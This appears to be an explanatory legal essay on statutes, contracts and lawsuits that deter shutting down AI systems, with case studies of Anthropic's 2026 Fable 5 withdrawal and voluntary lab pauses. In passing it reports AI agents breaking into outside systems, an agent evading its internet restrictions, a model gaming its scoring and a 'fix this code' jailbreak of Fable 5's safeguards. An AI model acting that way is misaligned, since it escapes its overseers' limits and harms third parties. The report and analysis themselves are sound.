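# Legal Barriers to Switching Off AI Systems

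## What switching off an AI system means and how law can deter it

A legal barrier to switching off an AI system is a statute, contract, court order or threat of a lawsuit that gives an organisation a reason to keep the system running when it could stop the system and might otherwise want to. Two related subjects have received far more attention. Computer scientists study whether an advanced system might resist shutdown, and legislators in several countries have begun to require that certain AI systems come with a means of stopping them. Legal barriers matter in the remaining case, where the switch works and someone is able to use it, but doing so could breach a duty or lead to court proceedings.

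A present-day AI system is built around a model, which is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a company produces by training on data. The file does nothing by itself. Computers have to run it, usually in a data centre, and ordinary software has to pass it requests and act on its output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, gives the example of email. When someone asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. Whoever controls that program can revoke its passwords or close its account, whatever the model produces.

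The developer is the company that trained the model and usually controls its weights. A deployer is a business or public body that uses the model in its own work. Often there is also a cloud host, which rents out the computers. Any of these can be an operator, meaning an organisation that runs the system and can stop it. In a large deployment, each may be able to stop only its own part.

### Five acts that share a name

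People use "switching off" for at least five different acts.

| Act | What ends | Who can normally do it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a session | One conversation or task | The user, the deployer or the developer | Everything else; the user can start again |
| Cutting off a customer | One account's access | Whoever supplies the account, often the developer or a cloud host | Service to all other customers |
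| Withdrawing a model | All customers' access | The developer, with the help of any partner that holds the weights | The model, in the developer's hands |
| Halting all computation | Every running copy | Whoever controls the machines | The stored weights, ready for a restart |
| Deleting the weights | The chance of a restart from those files | Every holder of a copy | Any copy that nobody has found |

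The distinctions come mostly from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on what a developer can do about a model that proves dangerous after release. They count session resets as a limit on a model's capability, because a model that restarts every few prompts cannot build on earlier ones. They also describe allowlisting, an intermediate option in which the developer cuts off everyone except a few approved customers, such as emergency services. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), places all these measures on a spectrum for developers to combine as needed. An operator worried about the legal consequences of switching off a system therefore has options short of a full shutdown, and the narrower ones will usually give fewer people grounds to complain.

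The acts differ in whom they harm. Ending a chat session seldom harms anyone, but it may if the system is an agent, meaning one that carries out long tasks through other software with little supervision. A halted agent can leave behind scheduled jobs and instructions it has already sent. Cutting off a customer creates one aggrieved party, who can consult its contract, while withdrawing a model affects every customer on the same day. Halting computation can also harm people who never dealt with the developer but relied on a product that a deployer built on the model. Deletion differs from the other acts because it is irreversible and because the weights may be evidence that a court wants to keep.

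They also differ in how much control they assume. O'Brien and colleagues limit their scheme to models that customers access through an interface controlled by the developer or another upstream party. Once a developer has published the weights, it can end its own service but cannot control the copies on other people's computers. The problem is milder when a business partner holds the weights under licence. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to specify beforehand, in their agreement with the partner, that it must comply when the developer decides to restrict or withdraw the model.

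### How law bears on the decision

The bluntest legal deterrent is a rule that makes stopping a system an offence. In one small example, Transport for London's byelaws, which Perez cites in his history of emergency stops, forbid anyone to stop an escalator except in an emergency, on pain of a fine. The exception means that a person standing at the button has to judge on the spot whether the situation counts as an emergency.

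A continuity duty is softer because it delays the end of a service rather than forbidding it. It obliges a supplier to keep the service running, or to give notice or get permission before ending it, and it can come from a statute, a licence or an ordinary contract. The delay is an inconvenience for most products, but if an AI system has begun to do something dangerous, a ninety-day notice period requires the supplier to keep it running when the supplier most wants it off.

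Under liability rules, an operator is free to switch off an AI system but may have to pay damages afterwards. Customers may sue for breach of contract, and people injured by the interruption may sue for negligence. Cutting the power to a chemical plant without regard to the state of the process, for example, can release the gas that the operator hoped to contain. American workplace-safety law therefore allows for a halt "in a safe and orderly manner" even where a court has found imminent danger. O'Brien and colleagues expect something comparable in industries that come to depend on AI models, and warn that a sudden shutdown could cause deaths in some of them. An operator may thus be liable for how it stopped a system, even if nobody disputes that it was right to stop it.

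An injunction, a court order to do or not do something, can forbid a shutdown before it happens. A rich enough operator that faces only damages can decide to pay them and shut the system down anyway, but an operator that defies an injunction is in contempt of court. The long dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company whose software collected data from LinkedIn's site, involved injunctions for both sides. After LinkedIn blocked the software, hiQ obtained a preliminary injunction against the block, which the federal appeals court affirmed twice. In November 2022, more than five years after the dispute began, the trial court upheld the terms in LinkedIn's user agreement that prohibited such collection, and the parties settled on a permanent injunction against hiQ. LinkedIn prevailed on its contract, but only after courts had sided with hiQ for years on whether LinkedIn could block the software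 in the meantime. hiQ's software was not an AI model, but Perez expects arguments over whether a service may block an AI agent to start from cases like this one.

Uncertainty about which of these applies can also deter a shutdown. A developer may have customers in dozens of countries, under contracts written without an emergency withdrawal in mind, and may have only an hour, at night, to decide. Statutes on AI give little help so far. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and found that those requiring some capacity to stop a system leave open who is liable when a stop turns out to be wrongful. An operator has to decide before it knows how a court would rule, so it may leave a system running even when the court would have sided with it.

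### A barrier to stopping and a missing power to order a stop

A legal barrier exists when a rule or the fear of a legal claim keeps an operator from switching off an AI system it would like to stop. This is easy to confuse with a gap in public authority, where the operator is content to keep the system running and no court or regulator has a clear enough power to make it stop.

American courts have used an algorithm called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew and challenged it in court, but in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use at sentencing, subject to cautionary limits. In Perez's account, COMPAS stayed in use because the courts that heard the challenges did not halt it and no institution had the job of suspending or withdrawing it. This explanation does not involve an operator who wanted to switch COMPAS off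 but feared the consequences.

The two problems call for different laws. Protecting operators from lawsuits does not stop an operator that wants to keep its system running. Giving a regulator the power to issue an emergency order, a binding instruction to limit or stop a system at once, does little for an operator that sees the danger first and has to act before an order arrives. An order that comes later may still help the operator answer its customers' claims. Much legal writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns government action. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), for instance, argues that international human-rights law already obliges states to regulate AI as a possible threat to human existence. A state could accept that argument in full without changing any supplier's notice period.

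### A worked example

In a fictional example with invented figures, a company runs an AI system and learns that it has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would do $5bn of harm. Society's expected loss from leaving the system on is 2% of $5bn, or $100m. The company expects to pay for only 10% of the harm, because some victims could not prove who had harmed them and others would never sue. Its own expected loss from leaving the system on is therefore $10m.

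Stopping the system would cost the company $15m in lost business. Customers might also sue over the interruption. The company's lawyers estimate a 20% chance of losing and damages of $50m, which adds an expected $10m and brings the total to $25m. Keeping the system running would cost the company only $10m, so it does not stop the system, although society stands to lose $100m.

In general the company stops only when

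s × p × H > B + q × D

where s is its share of the harm, p the chance of disaster, H the size of the harm, B the lost business, q the chance of losing the customers' lawsuit and D the damages in it. A legislature could act on either side. It could grant immunity, a rule that protects someone from lawsuits over a defined act, here a shutdown in good faith, and so remove q × D. Or it could raise s by making the company pay for more of any disaster, say 20%.

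| Rule | Expected cost of running on | Expected cost of stopping | The company | Level of risk at which it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $10m | $25m | keeps running | above 5% |
| Immunity only | $10m | $15m | keeps running | above 3% |
| 20% share only | $20m | $25m | keeps running | above 2.5% |
| Immunity and 20% share | $20m | $15m | stops | above 1.5% |

Immunity alone does not change the company's decision here, because the lost business by itself outweighs the company's small stake in the disaster. The higher share alone does not change the decision either, but the two together do.

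The last column shows the remaining gap between the private and public calculations. Suppose the customers' expected claims match their real expected losses, so that stopping costs society $25m in total. Stopping is then worthwhile for society whenever the risk exceeds 0.5%. Under the starting rules, the company would keep the system running at risks between 0.5% and 5%. Both reforms together would narrow that range to between 0.5% and 1.5%.

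Immunity can also lead an operator to stop too soon. On the same supposition, customers would still bear the $10m of expected loss but could no longer claim it from the operator. An operator with immunity and full responsibility for any disaster would therefore ignore that loss and stop at a risk of 0.3%. This is a reason to make immunity conditional on good faith and some care in how the operator stops.

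The calculation assumes that the company knows the 2% figure, that stopping removes the whole danger, and that the company could pay. A 20% share of $5bn is $1bn, and a company without that much money or insurance would in practice bear a smaller share, whatever the statute provides. The formula also cannot account for injunctions. If an immunity covered only damages, a customer could still ask a judge to forbid the shutdown.

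### Early writing on the reluctance to stop

Writers on AI risk described people's reluctance to switch off AI systems before they treated it as a legal matter. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, an introduction to the field from the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give dependence as one of two reasons this reluctance may develop. Society hands over functions one at a time because doing so is convenient, people lose the skills to do the work themselves, and AI systems become embedded in power grids or the internet. Many people may then oppose making the systems easy to deactivate, because an easy off switch puts reliable supply at risk.

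The other pressure is attachment. People will grow fond of systems that are charming, plead with the user not to turn them off, or imitate a dead relative. Proposals to destroy these systems would then cause outrage, and some people might want to protect them or grant them rights. Hendrycks and colleagues are describing social and competitive pressure and say little about law. Still, legislatures respond to pressures like these, with continuity duties for the first and prohibitions for the second.

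How far people will come to depend on AI systems is an open question, and relying on a system does not necessarily mean being unable to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegating work to AI does not by itself mean losing control, since people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In the worked example, a ready fallback (a weaker model, other software or a human process) lowers both the lost business and the damages.

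O'Brien and colleagues examined what deters an individual company from withdrawing a model. Withdrawal breaks the products customers have built on the model, which damages the developer's reputation. The developer also loses income during the outage and may lose the customers for good. A more cautious developer has no assurance that its rivals will show the same restraint, so it may bear these losses while they take its market. The only legal deterrent they list is the risk a developer runs if its service contracts do not properly cover its right to withdraw a model.

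The report therefore recommends that developers state in their terms that they may take such measures, and that they agree fallbacks in advance with customers in safety-critical work. This advice is sensible but, as the report acknowledges, limited. A contract can settle who pays, but a customer may still fail to build an adequate backup, and the people who depend on that customer will then suffer the outage. A contract between two companies also cannot waive a statute or bind an outsider who has a negligence claim.

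Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues also feared that companies would become less willing to take down their models over time, as the models were built into many other products. They offered no data for this, and little existed in 2023.

### What 1,400 incidents can and cannot tell

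Perez has since supplied the largest body of evidence on whether anyone stops harmful AI systems. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He developed his coding rules on 80 of them, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. The models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements with a procedure he had deposited publicly, under embargo, before applying it to the whole set.

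After he removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. He does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but he still recorded the case as one in which nothing stopped the system.

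Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations such as developers, 58 were orders by agencies or governments, 41 were court orders, 34 were cut-offs by a platform or cloud provider, and 32 were automatic cut-offs inside the system. Companies therefore sometimes switch systems off without an order. Stops were more frequent for systems that act with little supervision (32%) than for simple tools (18%), although Perez considers the classification by autonomy his least reliable.

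Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had a stop available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but lacked either legal or institutional authority (506 incidents) or technology (126). For physical harms, the missing element was usually technology, and authority was missing in only 20% of cases.

The finding that most reported incidents ran without a stop looks solid, but the 506 figure is much less certain. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on feasibility in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the stop and 0.32 for feasibility. Kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. No agreement figure exists for the division between legal and technical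 gaps, which depends heavily on a decision to class deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Perez also re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult, and changed five.

The database lists things that went wrong and became public, so it is unlikely to include shutdowns that quietly prevented harm. The 80% figure is therefore not the rate at which operators in general fail to stop dangerous systems.

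A more basic limit on what the study can show about deterrence is that it measures missing authority and missing capacity, not fear of being sued. None of its three main questions covers why an operator held back, and the 506 legal gaps are mostly cases in which nobody had clear authority to carry out or compel a stop. Operators that feared a lawsuit would more likely fall among the 340 incidents in which a stop was available but unused. But that group also includes public bodies that did not use a legal power, and the companies in it may have held back out of ignorance, indifference or a wish to keep making money. If an operator kept its system running for fear of a lawsuit and no harm followed, the case would not be in the database. Evidence of deterrence has to come from cases in which the operator, or somebody suing it, left a record of the reasons.

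## Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 under a US government order

On a Friday in June 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, declined a US government request to take down its newest model, Fable 5. It then received a binding order and took the model down that night. The order covered only some of the customers who lost access, which raises the question of what protected Anthropic against claims from the others.

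### From release to restoration

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect potentially dangerous requests and divert them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only through a programme for organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos models through the programme.

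The most detailed account of the next three days is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources. One source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials it had found a way round the safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

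Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not explain. Only Anthropic's side has described this deadline, which came before any written order. The models were still running when it passed.

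The written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the phone call. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

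The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and computing power for testing them.

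### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human specialists. The government feared that a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, would give those abilities to anyone with a Fable 5 account. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models comparable threats, because none surpassed Mythos's level.

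Officials also objected to how Anthropic had behaved. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company had dismissed the problem, and could have avoided the order by fixing it or pausing access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" an executive order on AI and cybersecurity from earlier that month. As Perez points out, however, that executive order expressly does not authorise compulsory approval of new models, so Anthropic broke no licensing rule by releasing one.

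Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed nothing special. It later ran the tasks in Amazon's report on other models, and three less capable ones, including a competitor's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could write such code too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

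Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and agreed. Her account appears in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi. Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review some code for security issues. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its repairs into scripts that tested them.

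The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of what the researchers extracted, although Anthropic ran the tests and chose the outside reader. The government never published a competing finding. A gap in a model's safeguards can still matter even if the first people to exploit it obtained nothing dangerous, because the next might. The blogger considers this reply and proposes settling it by testing whether the "fix this code" method gets Fable 5 to expose an exploitable flaw that Mythos had found in real software and weaker models had missed. He thinks Anthropic was right about the jailbreak but should, as a matter of political realism, have taken the model down while it argued.

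Anthropic's wider objection was to the standard for recalling a model. It said that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

### The legal authority for the order

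Bloomberg's publication of the letter on 16 June showed that it cited legal authority, although Perez describes the order's legal basis as unstated. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the same regime lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The letter did not give the factual case for using either provision.

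Both provisions fit the order badly. The regulation concerns a defined set of countries, while the order applied to every foreign person. It is also doubtful that someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export, because they get only answers to their prompts and never see the weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law did not cover it.

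The government's best answer may be that access allows distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's replies to a huge number of questions. If access makes copying possible, it might count as handing over the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this argument weak by analogy with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

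The department made its decision without a formal interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). House members had already written to Lutnick on 18 June to question what they called "a significant new application" of export-control powers (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

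Anthropic could have kept serving customers from American data centres on the theory that answers to prompts are not exports, but it would have risked prosecution if a court disagreed. The blogger thought Anthropic would probably win on the merits but expected a challenge to end most hope of a negotiated settlement. An operator has good reason to obey a doubtful order first when it carries criminal penalties.

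### Customers outside the order

Export rules define a foreign person as someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or as an entity incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore did not cover an American company staffed entirely by citizens, but such a company still lost access to Fable 5 that night. If the company had a contract for the service, Anthropic needed more than the order to justify cutting it off.

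Suppliers can usually rely on a suspension clause, which lists the circumstances in which they may interrupt service without breaking the contract. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a guide for British businesses, quotes the clause in Anthropic's standard terms. Anthropic may suspend a customer if serving that customer "is prohibited by applicable law" or would cause "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". The terms also exclude liability for any loss a customer suffers from a suspension. NEPIC considers such terms typical of AI and technology contracts, most of which let a supplier suspend an unlawful service, usually without liability.

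Applied to the order, the two grounds would protect Anthropic to different degrees.

| Customer | Did the order restrict service to it? | Anthropic's likely ground for suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Company incorporated abroad | Yes | The law prohibited the service |
| US company with some foreign staff | Yes, for those staff | Prohibition for the foreign staff; the cost of separating them from the rest |
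| US company with only citizens and lawful residents | No | The cost of establishing that no foreign person had access |

A company in the last row had the best claim. It could argue that the test under the clause is whether the law prohibits service to the particular customer, and that nothing prohibited Anthropic from serving that company. Anthropic would answer that it could not tell such a company from the others, so serving any account risked an offence. It would add that checking the nationality of everyone behind every account would have raised its costs materially.

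This answer looks strong for the night of 12 June but weaker for the period that followed, because a small firm could have offered proof of its employees' status within days, and Anthropic might have restored access to approved customers one by one. Anthropic did restore Mythos 5 to a limited group after 26 June, but only once the government had approved the group.

A telephone conversation on 12 June would have helped Anthropic's case. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order meant the model could not remain available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the report is accurate, the government wanted a complete withdrawal, though its letter did not demand one. But a telephone remark reported by unnamed people would protect Anthropic much less than a written requirement in the order.

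### What a customer could have recovered

If the suspension clause had failed, other common contract terms would still have limited a claim. An uptime promise commits a supplier to keep a service available for a stated share of each month. Fable 5 was off for more than 18 days of June, while a 99.9% promise permits only about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. But if the contract measures the availability of the supplier's service as a whole, a supplier whose other models were working may still have met its target.

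The usual remedy for missing an uptime target is a service credit, which is a discount on a later bill. Contracts often make this the only remedy for downtime, and many also exclude lost profits and cap total damages at the fees paid over some earlier period. Suppose a customer pays $20,000 a month and loses $400,000 of business during an outage. A 25% credit gives it $5,000. If it can sue for damages and the cap is twelve months' fees, it can recover at most $240,000. If a valid suspension clause excludes liability, it recovers nothing.

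Two other rules excuse a supplier that cannot perform. A force majeure clause covers events beyond a party's control, often including government action. Even without such a clause, American contract law generally excuses a party when complying with a government order makes performance impracticable. For a customer outside the order, both rules again depend on whether the government prevented the service or Anthropic chose to stop it because separating those customers from the ones the order covered was too hard.

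Anthropic might have been excused even if a court had ruled that the department had exceeded its powers. The general rule protects a party that complied in good faith with an order later found invalid, if it made reasonable efforts to avoid the order's effect. Anthropic had objected publicly and negotiated for the order's removal, which would have counted in its favour. The suspension clause is less certain to have protected it, because a customer could argue that an invalid order was never "applicable law".

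### A lawsuit against the government

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that builds software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. It told the court that it had at once lost its main development tool, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). No judge tested these claims. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

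The choice of defendant made practical sense because a company could get Fable 5 back only by having the order removed. A claim against Anthropic would at best have produced money, and the standard terms were an obstacle even to that. Neither Mayer Brown nor the Harvard Law Review mentions a customer suing Anthropic, although both discuss Legion's case. A customer may still have sued, and a business could have complained privately or gone to arbitration without leaving a public record.

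Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to individual subscribers who had upgraded to certain paid plans between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026, citing a single report in *Forbes*). Subscribers also lost part of a promotional period, because Anthropic had promised to include Fable 5 in paid plans until 22 June. When the model returned, Anthropic included it again, but only for up to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance. It extended this offer more than once, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic extends Claude Fable 5 access to July 19 amid user backlash*. None of these reports mentions credits or damages for business customers.

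### How businesses managed without the model

Businesses could fall back on Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, which were still running. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it. The withdrawal is therefore a mild test of what happens when a widely used model disappears. The same order against a model in use for two years would probably have caused far more damage.

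Switching to another model still took some work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide written during the suspension, advised companies to look for every internal tool that might call either model, including tools that automatically adopt the latest version. It also warned them to check their promises to customers and their regulators' requirements before sending work to a substitute. A regulated business may need to validate the substitute even if it handles the same requests. The guide does not show how many companies followed this advice.

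Mythos 5 was harder to replace because its users wanted abilities that weaker models lacked. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that companies had been using the Mythos preview to find flaws and test their defences, and that the halt left them less time to prepare for attackers with similar tools.

Some companies also prepared for another interruption. *The Verge*, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Alex Stamos said the industry was "awash" with backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and with open-weight models that companies could run themselves. Stamos, who had written an open letter opposing the order, gave no figures. If he was right, the order left customers better prepared for a later shutdown, but it also moved some of their work to suppliers that a US order might not reach.

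### What the order gave Anthropic and what it left out

Anthropic had much the same technical evidence before and after 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, but the order changed the cost of each choice. In terms of the earlier worked example, it added penalties to the cost of keeping Fable 5 running and made customers less likely to win in court over a withdrawal. It did not reduce the lost business, which may have been the largest cost for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

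A telephoned demand does not have the same legal effect as an order. If Anthropic had complied at 1 p.m., it could not easily have claimed that the law prohibited the service, because nobody had yet prohibited it. Neither ground that NEPIC quotes mentions a developer's own judgement that its model is dangerous, so a developer acting on that judgement would need to rely on another part of its terms. However, there is no sign that fear of liability to customers kept Anthropic from acting that morning, and the company said it considered the jailbreak minor. Anthropic did not want to stop the service and was then forced to, so the episode cannot show how often liability deters operators that do want to stop.

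The order also let customers blame the government rather than Anthropic, as Legion did when it chose whom to sue. A company that withdraws a model voluntarily has to defend its own decision.

The letter protected Anthropic less well than a carefully drafted emergency order would have. It restricted service only for foreign persons, although, if the reported conversation is accurate, the government wanted the models off for everyone. An instruction to suspend all access would have applied equally to every row of the table above. Because the letter was confidential, customers had only Anthropic's description of it for the first four days and could not check whether the company had gone further than required.

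The lack of stated reasons mainly affected how the suspension could end. The controls applied "until further notice", and Anthropic did not learn from the letter which danger it had to remove or what evidence would satisfy the department. Anthropic and officials worked that out in private over the next 18 days. Perez thinks existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of restoration, which is staged and conditional on evidence. During those 18 days, business customers could not tell whether to wait for Fable 5 or pay to rebuild their products on another model.

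## Voluntary pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their AI work without a government order. Most of these halts followed incidents in which AI agents under test broke into outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Almost everything they stopped was internal, such as training runs and tests of unreleased models, so the customer contracts that mattered when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 were barely relevant. The people with a possible legal complaint were shareholders and, if the companies had agreed to pause together, competition authorities and customers.

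### What the companies stopped

By 20 July OpenAI had suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks. Limited use inside the company had exposed failures that its tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued.

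OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra's release began in early September.

On 20 September an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and decided never to resume training that model. According to its report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, it then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause seems to have applied only inside the company, because a later OpenAI statement, quoted in Asianet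 Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, described restarting training and "internal inference" on 1 October. Read literally, though, the pause could have included customers' use of Astra, since inference means running a trained model. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

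Anthropic halted less than OpenAI did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, a brief pause in its own tests, and a pause of several weeks in the riskier settings it used for reinforcement learning. In February it had already discarded three days of training on a model that had begun to game its scoring. In April it had frozen all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

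| What stopped | When | Effect on paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | None reported |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | No service lost; future models possibly later |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October | None reported |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | No access to a new product |
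| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | After the July incidents; running again by 31 August | None; outside testers had to wait |
| Anthropic: riskier training settings | Several weeks; some still off on 31 August | None reported |
| Anthropic: work on most new product features | Spring 2026 | Later improvements; existing service continued |

### Whether companies stop freely when no outsider has a claim

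The table fits the idea that an operator stops readily when no outsider can sue. Both companies halted several unfinished training runs, which nobody had bought. But the lack of customers may matter as much for commercial reasons as for legal ones, since a company that pauses research keeps its revenue. The incidents also didn't give either company much reason to withdraw a product. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were being tested with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the company's public products would probably have prevented the breach.

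OpenAI was slow to stop the run in the September incident, though no customer or court caused the delay. The company had announced in August that staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert. In September, staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. An automatic stop had failed, and Business Standard reports that this led to confusion over whether the run should have stopped.

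The two companies also had much the same legal freedom but took different public positions. In mid-August Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were good enough to make slowing down unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training.

OpenAI interrupts paying customers on a small scale. Astra runs with a monitor that halts suspicious activity, and OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes halt legitimate work. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a business runs through its own software ends without that option. OpenAI accepted the risk of complaints about lost tasks when it designed the product. But one interrupted task does little harm, and OpenAI warned customers before the sale.

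Even a research pause can involve outsiders with contractual rights, because developers rent much of their computing power years ahead. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110bn with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5bn with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The SpaceXAI payments should reach about $3.1bn a month once all the capacity is available. At that rate, a two-week pause that left all of that capacity idle would waste about $1.4bn. Pausing would not breach the contract, and Anthropic could use the machines to serve customers instead, but the payments make a long pause harder to afford.

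### What shareholders could do

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put its interests before their own. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were properly informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court will not consider whether a pause was wise.

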